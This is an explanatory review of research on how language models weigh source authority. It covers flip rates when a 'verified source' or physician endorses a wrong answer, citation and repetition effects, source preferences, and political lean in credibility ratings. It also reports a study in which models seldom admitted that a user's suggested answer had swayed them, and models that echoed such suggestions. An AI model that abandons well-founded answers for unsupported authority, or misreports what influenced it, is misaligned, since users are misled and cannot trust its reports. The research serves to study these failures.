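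Some answers would change even without an endorsement. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, and even at zero an online service may give different answers to the same prompt. A model that reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the other 40 will get about 10 of those right by luck, for a total of 70. If it guesses again, about 2.5 of those 10 answers will switch to the wrong option the researcher had picked to endorse. That is a flip rate of nearly 4% of the 70 correct answers, without any endorsement. Researchers can measure this floor by asking each question twice with no endorsement, and a flip rate of 5% is hard to interpret without it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) instead samples every combination of conditions repeatedly at a temperature above zero. Ravikiran and Vohra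 report no floor for flips to the endorsed wrong option, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs.

The answer format also limits what an experiment can show. A single-letter reply leaves no room to point out that two pages disagree or to ask who did the verifying. Schuster and colleagues repeat part of their experiment with a "Can't be answered" option to see whether the preferences persist. Kumar and Chopra prefer free answers, partly because a model might recognise a multiple-choice question as a test and behave differently. But someone has to interpret free answers. "I had five, but this page says six" could be a changed answer, a refusal to choose or a helpful warning. The most informative studies would report all the outcomes: answers kept, endorsed answers adopted, other wrong answers, and refusals.

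Another language model often grades the answers. It may misread a hedged answer, or be swayed by the words "verified source" if the answer repeats them. Khurana and colleagues give their grader the correct answers and compare its grades with human labels on 1,500 outputs. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues remove site names and web addresses before a model judges whether a search result meets the user's requirements. In their tests, the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

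Well-known falsehoods make poor test material. If a note attributes the claim that vaccines cause autism to a health agency, a model may reject the claim because its training text contains hundreds of rebuttals. It may also have learned that the agency has said the opposite, and so reject the attribution as well as the claim. Neither response shows how the model would treat an unfamiliar error from the same agency. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using obscure or fictional claims, or by using the same false claim under every source label and recording how often the model accepts it with no label.

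Finally, to test deference, the question has to be about the claim itself, such as whether the museum closes at six. Liao and Cao ask whether a page is "a credible, trustworthy news source", which a reader could reasonably answer from the outlet's name alone. They also ask whether the article cites specific sources, which checks that the model can read the sourcing, but neither question is about whether the claim is true. Schuster and colleagues ask models directly which source is more credible and compare the replies with the choices the same models make between conflicting facts, since the two can differ.

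### When a label effect is a mistake

Changing only the source's label can show that a model is sensitive to labels, but not that it defers too much, since even a small difference in reliability can justify its choice. Likewise, when claims about a fictional museum conflict, a model that sides with the civil registry over an anonymous account may be doing what a careful reader would.

A conflict between a source's authority and its evidence reveals more when the researcher adds something whose value is known. For example, a second copy of the same account's report should count for nothing, so a model that is swayed by it gives the source too much weight. Swapping the sources' track records exposes the opposite error, in which a model gives a source too little weight.

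Switching to a wrong answer because someone endorsed it can show misplaced deference, depending on who the endorser is. An unexplained "verified" is no reason to abandon a well-founded answer, but an expert's word might be. Suppose there are two possible closing times, and the model is right about such things 80% of the time and experts 95% of the time. The model's own answer of five starts with odds of 4 to 1. An expert's statement that it is six has a likelihood ratio of 19, so the odds become 19 to 4 in favour of six. The model ought to switch, even though the researcher knows that this particular expert is wrong. Ravikiran and Vohra say that their flip rate measures how stable answers are and doesn't prove that deferring was irrational. To judge whether it was, researchers need to know how confident the model was and how reliable it had reason to think the endorser was.

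Factorial designs can provide the strongest evidence, but the override ratio alone is not enough, because a ratio above 1 may be reasonable. If the tourist office is right about closing times 95% of the time and the forum 60%, a reader with no other information should be 35 points more confident in the tourist office, which matches the authority effect in the example. It is more revealing when the model sides with the more prestigious source against evidence that it could fully assess for itself.

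Hiding and restoring the labels on real search results again shows only that the model is sensitive to them. Some of that sensitivity may be reasonable, since a site's name can indicate things that a short extract leaves out. Inversions come closer to showing a mistake. Suppose a user asks for a museum that is open until six and has step-free access. If the model passes over a listing that states both for a better-known site's listing that states only the hours, the label has led it to choose a result that leaves out something the user asked for. The better-known site might still deserve some credit for accuracy, so the test is most convincing when the researcher has checked that both listings are true.

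## Do models abandon correct answers when an authority endorses a wrong one?

Many models do, even when the authority offers no evidence. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions that each listed a right answer and a wrong one from the same category, and had the models reply in a short sentence. They then added a note crediting the wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the eight models gave up between 45% and 88% of the answers they had first got right. Qwen3.5-27B first said correctly that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, then changed its answer to Saturn. OLMo-3.1-32B changed its answer for the number of human ribs from 24 to 22.

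| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Flip rate (of answers first correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro rarely flipped. The scoring software could read only 77% of its answers, but that share was the same with and without the note, so the note probably didn't produce many flips that the software couldn't read. Nobody has explained why Gemini differs. Its low flip rate alone doesn't show that it uses sources well.

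The percentages depend a good deal on the setup. Qwen gave the endorsed wrong answer 50% of the time in this comparison but 85% of the time in the test that varied the note's position, which used different items.

The wording of the note matters too. In all five open-weight models (those anyone can download), a note that one source suggested the answer "might be" the wrong one had the least effect, and the "verified" note had the most. Gemma-4 answered about 13% of questions wrongly after the hedged note, hardly more than with no note. That rose to 21% when the note called the wrong answer "strongly suggested", and to about 66% when it mentioned a verified source. The notes differ in both certainty and claimed authority, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate authority. In the example of the French kings, a flat statement that the answer was the eleventh century didn't change Qwen's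 answer either, which suggests that certainty alone wasn't enough, at least for that one question.

### When is switching a mistake?

Every flip produces a wrong answer, but switching can still be reasonable when the source is right more often than the model, as with the expert in the closing-time example. Grok-4.20 was right 91% of the time without a note, so it should follow a verified source that is right 99% of the time.

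Grok also has to decide whether to believe that the source is verified. Suppose that a source falsely described as verified is no better than a coin toss, and let *t* be the probability that the description is true. Following the note is the better policy only if:

0.99*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*) > 0.906, which means *t* > 0.83

So Grok would need to be at least 83% confident in the note's description of a source that the note doesn't name. That confidence might be reasonable if a trustworthy user had checked the source and written the note, but it would not be if the note came from a stranger's web page.

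The same calculation gives a very different result for OLMo-3.1. Its accuracy without a note was 47%, about chance, so it should follow any source that is even slightly better than chance. Its flip rate of 83% is therefore weak evidence of misplaced deference. Grok's flip rate is much stronger evidence. Grok answered about nine in ten questions correctly without a note and abandoned almost nine in ten of those answers, so it must have abandoned many that even a very reliable source should not have overturned.

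A model can go wrong by giving a source too much weight, or by believing a false description of the source and giving it the weight it would deserve if the description were true. If a company labels its own database "verified", the model has some reason to believe the label, and the company is responsible for making it true. Kumar and Chopra's note is too vague to distinguish these mistakes, so their flip rates combine both.

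Four open-weight models gave the wrong answer less often when the note endorsing it appeared in a retrieved-document block than when it appeared beside the question. That drop was appropriate, but they still gave the endorsed wrong answer 41–70% of the time when the note was in the document block, which is high if only the document vouches for the claim.

A model that goes along with a claim does not necessarily believe it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when an unmodified small model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source, and its internal activity still represented the fact as false.

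### Doctors and students

Mammen and colleagues tested whether the effect grows with the endorser's expertise. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying that a person of a given rank thought a particular option was correct. The ranks in medicine ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, and only the rank changed.

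The pattern is clearest for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The model got 54.3% right with no endorsement. The table shows how its accuracy changed, in percentage points, and how its confidence changed when the endorsed answer was wrong. The researchers measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option, so a negative change in entropy means the model became more confident.

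| Endorser | Accuracy, right answer endorsed | Accuracy, wrong answer endorsed | Entropy, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | +0.13 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +0.11 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +0.11 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | −0.26 |

When a student or resident endorsed a wrong answer, the model became slightly less certain and mostly kept its own answer. When a physician endorsed one, it changed 61% of its answers and became more confident. A user who relied on low confidence to spot errors would have had less warning when the model was most often wrong.

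Mammen and colleagues conclude that models put a source's credibility ahead of whether the answer is correct. Their figures also support the view that this deference is reasonable. This model gained 38.1 points when the physician was right and lost 35.6 when the physician was wrong, so physicians' endorsements would help it overall if physicians were right more than about 48% of the time. Most physicians presumably are on licensing questions. For a model that gets barely half of the questions right, deferring to a physician is sensible, and a careful reader would also give more weight to higher ranks.

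The model did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one, as though a student's support counted against an answer. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B show the same pattern on these questions. A first-year student should still do better than chance, so these models appear to give low-ranking sources too little weight.

Other parts of the study are less informative. On the algebra problems, which have five options, the models got only 18–36% right with no endorsement. Some improved when somebody endorsed a wrong answer. Phi-4, for instance, gained 14 points after a wrong hint from a high-school student. A wrong hint shouldn't help, so these results probably reflect how the study extracted answers more than deference to students. Mammen and colleagues took the answers directly from the probabilities of the option letters, without having the models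 write anything. They report that reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others, but these models had no chance to work through the problems in writing, as they normally do before answering.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague, did let models reason. It started with medical questions that three small models had answered correctly. When a wrong hint was attributed to a physician, the models got only 15–34% of these questions right. The same hint from a first-year student had far less effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably restore the correct answers.

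One of their examples shows a clear error of judgement. The question asks what the urine of a diabetic man would show after three days without insulin. Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the physician's option, which lists bicarbonate as raised. The model didn't need the physician's opinion as a substitute for its own reasoning, which had already ruled that option out.

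### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared the influence of experts with that of friends and other language models. They gave four models 900 yes/no questions, divided equally among reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. The prompt then said that one, three, five or nine people or models had given a particular answer. The researchers chose that answer at random, so it was right about half the time whoever supposedly gave it.

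The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had endorsed it. On a yes/no question, a model that makes a mistake on its own will match the endorsement by accident, so the error rates without an endorsement are roughly what we would expect if the group had no influence.

| Task | No endorsement (range across models) | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|---|
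| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about the same effect on the models as nine language models did. On the factual tasks, both groups had little effect, while experts had a large one. For the moral questions, a "wrong" answer is only one that disagrees with the dataset's label.

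In a second experiment, the models being tested received opposite answers from a person and a language model. They usually kept the answer they had given without advice. When the person was an expert, they changed 7% of their reading-comprehension answers, and 91% of those changes were towards the expert. When the person was a friend, they changed 4%, and 40% of those changes were towards the friend. Expertise seems to matter more here than being human, although there was no test with a language model described as an expert.

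If nine independent experts, each right 80% of the time, agree on a yes/no question, the odds are more than 260,000 to 1 that they are right. A model that accepted the prompt as true should therefore have followed the experts almost every time, but these models followed wrong experts in well under half of the factual cases. The researchers didn't tell the models that the endorsements were random, so much of the harm comes from a false statement about what experts had said. The reading-comprehension result is more worrying because the prompt included a passage about the question. Where the passage settled the answer, the experts' opinion should have made little difference.

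Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much weight one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, gave each group on the reading questions. When the group was wrong, nine experts multiplied the odds on their answer by about 2,900, nine language models by about 40, and nine friends by about 10. Nine independent people who were each right 71% of the time would justify a factor of 2,900. But in the second experiment, a single wrong expert multiplied the odds by about 20, even when a language model disagreed with the expert. The model evidently didn't count nine experts as nine times the evidence of one, which is sensible if experts might be repeating each other.

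### Do citations work the same way?

The results for citations look similar at first. Khurana and colleagues built 220,564 prompts from true and false claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and attached either a real or a fabricated citation to each. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models they tested:

- Llama 3.1 8B, 22.3 points
- GPT 5.4 mini, 19.6
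- Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.0
- Gemma 4 31B, 10.2
- Phi-4 Mini, 3.8
- Gemma 3 4B, 3.7
- DeepSeek V3.2, 3.2

The citations in these prompts support the claims, so a model that deferred to them would accept more of the true claims and make fewer errors. Denying a true claim because it comes with a citation is more like scepticism than deference. Khurana and colleagues instead interpret the result as authority overriding what the models know.

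Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini, the three models whose errors on true claims rose most. The simplest explanation is that a citation made these models more inclined to reject whatever claim it was attached to, which helped when the claim was false and hurt when it was true. Khurana and colleagues suggest that citations prompt closer scrutiny of false claims, but closer scrutiny should have helped with true claims as well.

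The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, with increases of up to 4.6 points on the false ones. They may have accepted some false claims because of the citations, which would be deference, but the extra text could equally have distracted them. DeepSeek's errors on false claims barely changed.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. For GPT 5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated citations. The citations gave so little detail that the models could hardly distinguish real ones from fabricated ones.

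The largest effects are in general knowledge, where Llama and Claude Haiku each got about 77% of true claims wrong when a fabricated citation came with them. The claims in this set are from Wikipedia, which has no structured academic citations, so their "real" citations come from other fields. The comparison between real and fabricated citations therefore means little here. Many of the fabricated citations were also from the wrong field. If a prompt credits a fact about a film to a medical journal, the attribution is implausible, and this may lead a model to reject the fact as well.

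The legal results support this explanation. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of legal claims with legal citations and 36% of those with citations from other fields. All seven models made more errors on legal claims when the citations came from other fields. The models apparently responded to whether the citation fitted the claim, which is reasonable to notice, although a mismatched citation doesn't make the claim false.

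The grading makes it hard to tell whether the models were deferring or doubting. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, marked each answer as containing a hallucination (a false statement) or not. Its marks agreed well with those of human annotators, but a yes or no can't show whether a model denied the claim, accepted it and added a false detail, or said something wrong about the citation. Separate labels for the verdict on the claim and the verdict on the citation would settle the question.

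The paper also says that a true claim with a fabricated citation was the worst condition for every model, but its own figures for Gemma 3 4B contradict this. That model made errors on 24% of such claims and on 42% of false claims with no citation.

The prestige of the venue made almost no difference to error rates, which varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across four tiers of journals and other venues and never rose or fell steadily from one tier to the next. This is surprising given the large effect of medical rank. One possible reason is that the comparison appears to combine true and false claims. If a famous journal made a model 10 points more likely to accept any claim, errors would fall by 10 points on true claims and rise by 10 on false ones, and the average error rate would stay the same. Ruling this out would require acceptance rates for each tier, reported separately for true and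 false claims.

### Are stronger models more resistant?

Some models do, at least when the authority is the person asking. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects, then repeated each question with a confident statement from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a wrong option was correct. GPT-4 chose the expert's option 80% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4% for GPT-5.

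These are raw rates, not flip rates. GPT-5 sided with the expert 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had already given the same wrong answer unprompted. For the questions each model first answered correctly, the paper's data give flip rates of 74% for GPT-4, 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain GPT-4's behaviour. It chose the expert's wrong option on 94% of the international law questions, although it had answered 85% of them correctly on its own. It did better on elementary mathematics, following the expert 43% of the time. That difference is reasonable, because someone who can work out the answer doesn't need an expert's opinion.

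GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5 but still abandoned 45% of its correct answers in Kumar and Chopra's test, so the problem isn't limited to older models. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly. In *PARROT*, the user is the expert and the model picks a letter, while in Kumar and Chopra's test the authority is an outside source and the model writes a sentence. This difference in authority probably explains part of the gap, since GPT-5.4 was barely affected when Kumar and Chopra had the user claim to be an expert.

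As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of this kind on the strongest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The nearest recent evidence is about whether models admit to being influenced. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven frontier models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. They asked each model to end its reply by naming any information it had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included but rarely did otherwise.

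Nine of the eleven models acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced their answer only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. A user who mentions an answer and hears it back may therefore think the model has confirmed it independently, when the model is only repeating it.

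## Which sources do models prefer when the content is the same?

In the endorsement tests, a single source conflicted with the model's own answer. A model that searches the web also has to choose between sources, which may contradict each other or have much the same content.

### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models from four families on their 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, buildings and products. They first gave one claim in each pair a source and marked the other "No source available". All 13 models favoured the claim with a source, whatever the source type.

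They then compared government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts with each other. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last.

This order is reasonable for the study's questions. The researchers matched the agencies to the subject, so a civil registry might supply a person's details. A registry records dates of birth, a newspaper usually repeats them from another source, and a stranger on social media may be guessing. The order would be harder to defend if the agency had a stake in the answer. Schuster and colleagues don't claim the order is right, and they point out that lobbyists can capture institutions.

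All the models also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Most models slightly preferred local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people. Research finds that people tend to trust men more, so the models don't simply reproduce human habits here. The weak effect of academic titles is surprising given the large effect of medical rank in Mammen and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that a physician's rank is relevant to a medical question, whereas a professor has no special knowledge of where a company has its headquarters.

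For Gemma-3-4B, having a source mattered far more than which source it was. Attributing a claim to a government agency raised the probability that the model would choose it by 29.6 percentage points when the other claim had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other claim came from a social media account.

Schuster and colleagues also let the models answer "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 3% when neither claim had a source, even though nothing in the input could settle the question. Adding sources, which should make abstaining less likely, lowered Qwen2.5-32B's probability of abstaining from 59% to 46% but raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 46% to 56%. With this option available, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order as before.

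### Repeating a claim

The models' preference for government sources was easy to overturn. When Schuster and colleagues included the social media claim twice, all 13 models switched to it. The researchers tried three arrangements, each with one table of facts from a government agency against the claim.

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in source preference, in points |
|---|---|
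| In two tables, from two different accounts | 33.9 |
| In two tables, both from the same account | 30.0 |
| In one table that names two accounts | 6.2 |

Switching from the agency's answer to the accounts' answer could be reasonable when two accounts agree. Suppose the agency is right 95% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and the accounts checked the fact independently. If each account is right 70% of the time, their combined likelihood ratio is about 5, below the agency's 19, so the model should stay with the agency. If each is right 85% of the time, the ratio is about 32, so the model should switch.

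No such assumption can justify the whole pattern. A second copy from the same account adds no evidence, yet it moved the models almost as far as a second account did. Two accounts named above a single table provide as much evidence as two accounts with a table each, yet they hardly moved the models. The models apparently responded to the repeated text rather than to the number of sources behind it.

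Most models also preferred a claim repeated without a source to one that appeared once with a source. The effect of repetition was stronger when neither claim had a source, so the source labels did reduce it somewhat. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Similarly, people tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A model that searches the web could be misled this way when ten sites carry the same press release.

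### Journals, newspapers and shops

Invented sources show how models treat a type of source, but with real names, a model can also draw on what it learned in training about a particular newspaper or journal. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested whether 12 models do this. In one comparison, the researchers showed each model two news stories with the same meaning under the names of different outlets and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar comparisons with research papers and online shops.

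Larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, had stronger preferences than the smallest Llama and Qwen models. Models with strong preferences mostly ranked the sources alike. Preferences varied more between news outlets than between journals or shops.

Models often preferred a source more strongly on its own subject, as a careful reader would. They chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Some choices are harder to defend. For papers on computational linguistics, models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

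The researchers also replaced the names with a single credential, such as a number of followers or a founding date. Models consistently preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Their preferences on other credentials were inconsistent. Some models preferred news sources with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer. Wording also affected the models' preferences, since they gave different weight to "established in" a certain year and to the equivalent age in years.

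Models can also favor a source less when it appears under a different name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck. When a handle or web address resembled the brand name, models usually treated the two alike. This helps genuine outlets, but it could also help an impostor with a similar handle.

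Models behaved differently when given real offers from Amazon sellers they were unlikely to know, relying mostly on price and customer ratings. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price, and Mistral Nemo to ratings. Ratings are closer to a track record than a brand name is, though sellers can manipulate them.

### Stated and actual preferences

Asking a model which sources it prefers can give misleading answers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* compared the source rankings models gave when asked directly with the rankings implied by their choices between stories. The two agreed closely in some cases and hardly at all in others. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, tended to favour sources with fewer followers when asked to compare sources directly, but sources with more followers when choosing between stories.

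Schuster and colleagues made the same check by asking models which of two sources was more credible, with no conflicting facts to resolve. They compared these stated preferences with the preferences models showed when facts conflicted, across 15 pairs of source types and 13 models. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference pointed the same way but was stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B rated older people as more credible but sided with younger people when facts conflicted.

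The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their choices. A developer who relied on asking models which sources they prefer would therefore tend to find stronger and more uniform preferences than users would encounter.

### Real news stories

In ordinary use, articles differ in content as well as source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. The researchers compared its choices when the outlets' names were hidden, shown, or swapped between articles.

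Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. They also chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so a good part of the pattern comes from the names rather than the articles' content. The names can't explain any imbalance that remains when they are hidden. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference.

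Whether this preference is mistaken depends on how reliable the outlets are, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Recommending one paper out of ten

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested how far a recommendation depends on a paper's credentials. They wrote 250 questions on computer science and matched each with ten real papers. Each paper was listed with its title, abstract, venue (the journal or conference), citation count, and its authors' institutions and h-indices (an h-index of 20 means an author has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Eight models each recommended one paper per question. The researchers then swapped credentials between high-standing and low-standing papers, left the titles and abstracts unchanged, and asked the models again.

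The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. The rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include prompts that told the models to ignore prestige. With neutral instructions, the average was 44.2%.

The 39.2% doesn't measure the effect of the credentials alone, because some recommendations would have changed anyway. The researchers ran each combination only once, at the models' default settings, and never measured how often a choice changes when the list stays the same.

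The paper's own data provide a way around this problem. Randomness can change individual recommendations but shouldn't systematically move them from one group of papers to another.

| Paper's original standing | Share of the list | Share of recommendations, real credentials | Share of recommendations, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
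| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent papers | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

High-standing papers lost 19.6 points when some of them took on weaker credentials, so the credentials must have changed at least about a fifth of the recommendations. The rest of the 39.2% could be due to credentials or to chance. After the swap, each group's share was close to its share of the list. Content may still have mattered, because the swap set content and credentials against each other and their effects may have partly cancelled out.

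The direction of the changes is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with higher standing. Jinadu and colleagues explain that the swap mixed up the order of prestige and spread out the choices. The figure doesn't show that models avoid prestige either. Most of the original choices were high-standing papers, and if the comparison uses their original scores, few changes could go to a paper with higher standing.

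In another condition, the researchers gave middling papers elite credentials and left the other papers alone. This time 68.2% of the changes were towards higher standing, which is better evidence that the models favour prestige. But only 21.7% of recommendations changed, and the share going to middling papers rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. Many of these changes may therefore be random variation.

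Jinadu and colleagues count any change in recommendation caused by credentials as bias, because the user asked for the paper that best addressed the question. This standard is too strict if "best" includes the quality of the work. The model sees only an abstract, while a good conference's reviewers have usually read the whole paper, so acceptance there is some evidence of quality. The researchers had no independent ratings of how well each paper answered the question, so they can't say whether credentials made the recommendations worse.

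### Why the venue matters in one task and not in another

To find out which credentials mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues gave three small models lists in which all ten entries had the same title and abstract and differed only in their credentials. They then estimated each credential's relative influence, scaled so that the values add up to 1.

| Credential | Relative influence |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.35 |
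| Median h-index of the authors | 0.29 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.19 |
| Citations | 0.14 |
| Institution | 0.03 |

Venue had the largest effect of any single credential, although the two measures of the authors' standing had a larger combined effect. The effects were small in absolute terms. By the paper's estimates, a venue one standard deviation more prestigious would raise a paper's chance of being picked from 10% to about 12%.

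In Khurana and colleagues' citation benchmark, by contrast, the prestige of the venue hardly affected how often models made errors about a claim. The two results are compatible, because a small influence is easier to detect when the options are closely matched. Suppose a famous venue doubles the odds that a model chooses a paper or accepts its claim. If two papers are equally suitable, the chance of choosing the one from the famous venue rises from 50% to 67%. If the model is 95% sure that a claim is false, the chance of accepting it rises only from 5% to about 10%.

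The tasks also differed. Jinadu and colleagues showed models ten venues side by side and asked them to name the best paper, and a venue is some evidence of a paper's quality. Khurana and colleagues showed models one citation at a time, and the models could often judge correctly whether the claim was true without it.

### The same opinion from different authors

An author's name or nationality can also change how a model judges an opinion. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement, first with no author named and then under nine attributions, including "a person from China" and the name of another model.

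When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater model. It fell in all four models when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". Agreement fell most, by 6.2 points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed. On international relations, it fell by 24.4 points in DeepSeek Reasoner and 14.2 in Grok 2, but only 2.6 in o3-mini.

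One statement argued that the world should recognise Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained the lower rating by saying that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. This is a poor reason to reject an argument that the model could read in full.

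The effect wasn't uniform. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed 1.2 points more with statements attributed to a Chinese author than with unattributed ones, and 1.5 points less with those attributed to an American. Agreement was already so high without an author that the experiment could detect decreases much more easily than increases.

Khurana and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied the region suggested by an author's surname. In the three models they tested most fully, error rates differed by at most 1.9 points between regions. A surname is a weaker hint than an explicit nationality, and most of the factual claims in the study have little to do with national politics.

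### How accurate are the preferences?

A preference for some sources is useful if those sources are more reliable. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, later updated with models from 2024) compared models' ratings of news sites with experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. The expert scores combined six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, researchers and rating organisations.

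The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and experts. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. They learned from much of the same text, so even nine matching ratings are far from independent.

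Some errors occurred because the site was unfamiliar to the model. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Declining is the better response, but it leaves many obscure sites unrated.

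Politics explains some of the remaining disagreement. Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' score from each model's score, so that a real difference in credibility between outlets wouldn't count as bias. All nine models still leaned towards liberal outlets. This suggests that the preference for left-leaning sources in the AllSides experiment isn't entirely due to those sources' better records, although that experiment used different models. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards outlets on that side.

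*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), which shares its name with Khurana and colleagues' benchmark, instead compared five models' ratings of 10,000 websites with the sites' PageRank. A site's PageRank is higher when many other sites link to it, especially sites with high scores. With the best rating method for each model, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.75.

These correlations are higher than those with experts' ratings, which may mean that models have learned more about how prominent a site is than about how reliable it is. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and sites, and Yao and colleagues built each list to span the whole range from obscure to famous, which makes a high correlation more likely. They acknowledge that a respected specialist blog can have a lower PageRank than a general news aggregator, and that some official websites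 score poorly because few sites link to them.

The models were much better at telling a famous site from an obscure one than at comparing similarly ranked sites. When two sites were more than five levels apart on a ten-level scale, four of the models chose the higher-ranked one at least 98% of the time. The fifth often failed to answer in the required format. When the sites were less than two levels apart, the same four models were right only 24–52% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so the lowest scores are odd. They may partly reflect pairs with equal PageRank, where neither choice could be right. Showing the models text from the pages raised their accuracy on these close pairs to 64–84% but usually made their rankings of longer lists worse.

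Even imperfect ratings can improve answers. Yao and colleagues gave the models 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. The models got 51–58% right when they used all the pages, and 63–77% when they first rated the sites by web address and used only the page from the top-rated one. When they used only the page that seemed most relevant to the question, they got 38–63% right.

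The researchers mixed prominent and obscure sites and chose subjects on which obscure sites often mislead, so the test favours selecting pages by prominence. Doing so could make the answers worse on a subject that a small specialist site covers better than a large general one.

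## Does a source's authority outweigh better evidence?

It can, but a lot depends on the task. When models judge a news page or choose a search result, a familiar name often counts for more than better content. The name may hardly matter when they judge an argument they can read in full. Some capable models make the opposite mistake and ignore a source's track record.

Answering the question takes experiments that vary both the source and the content.

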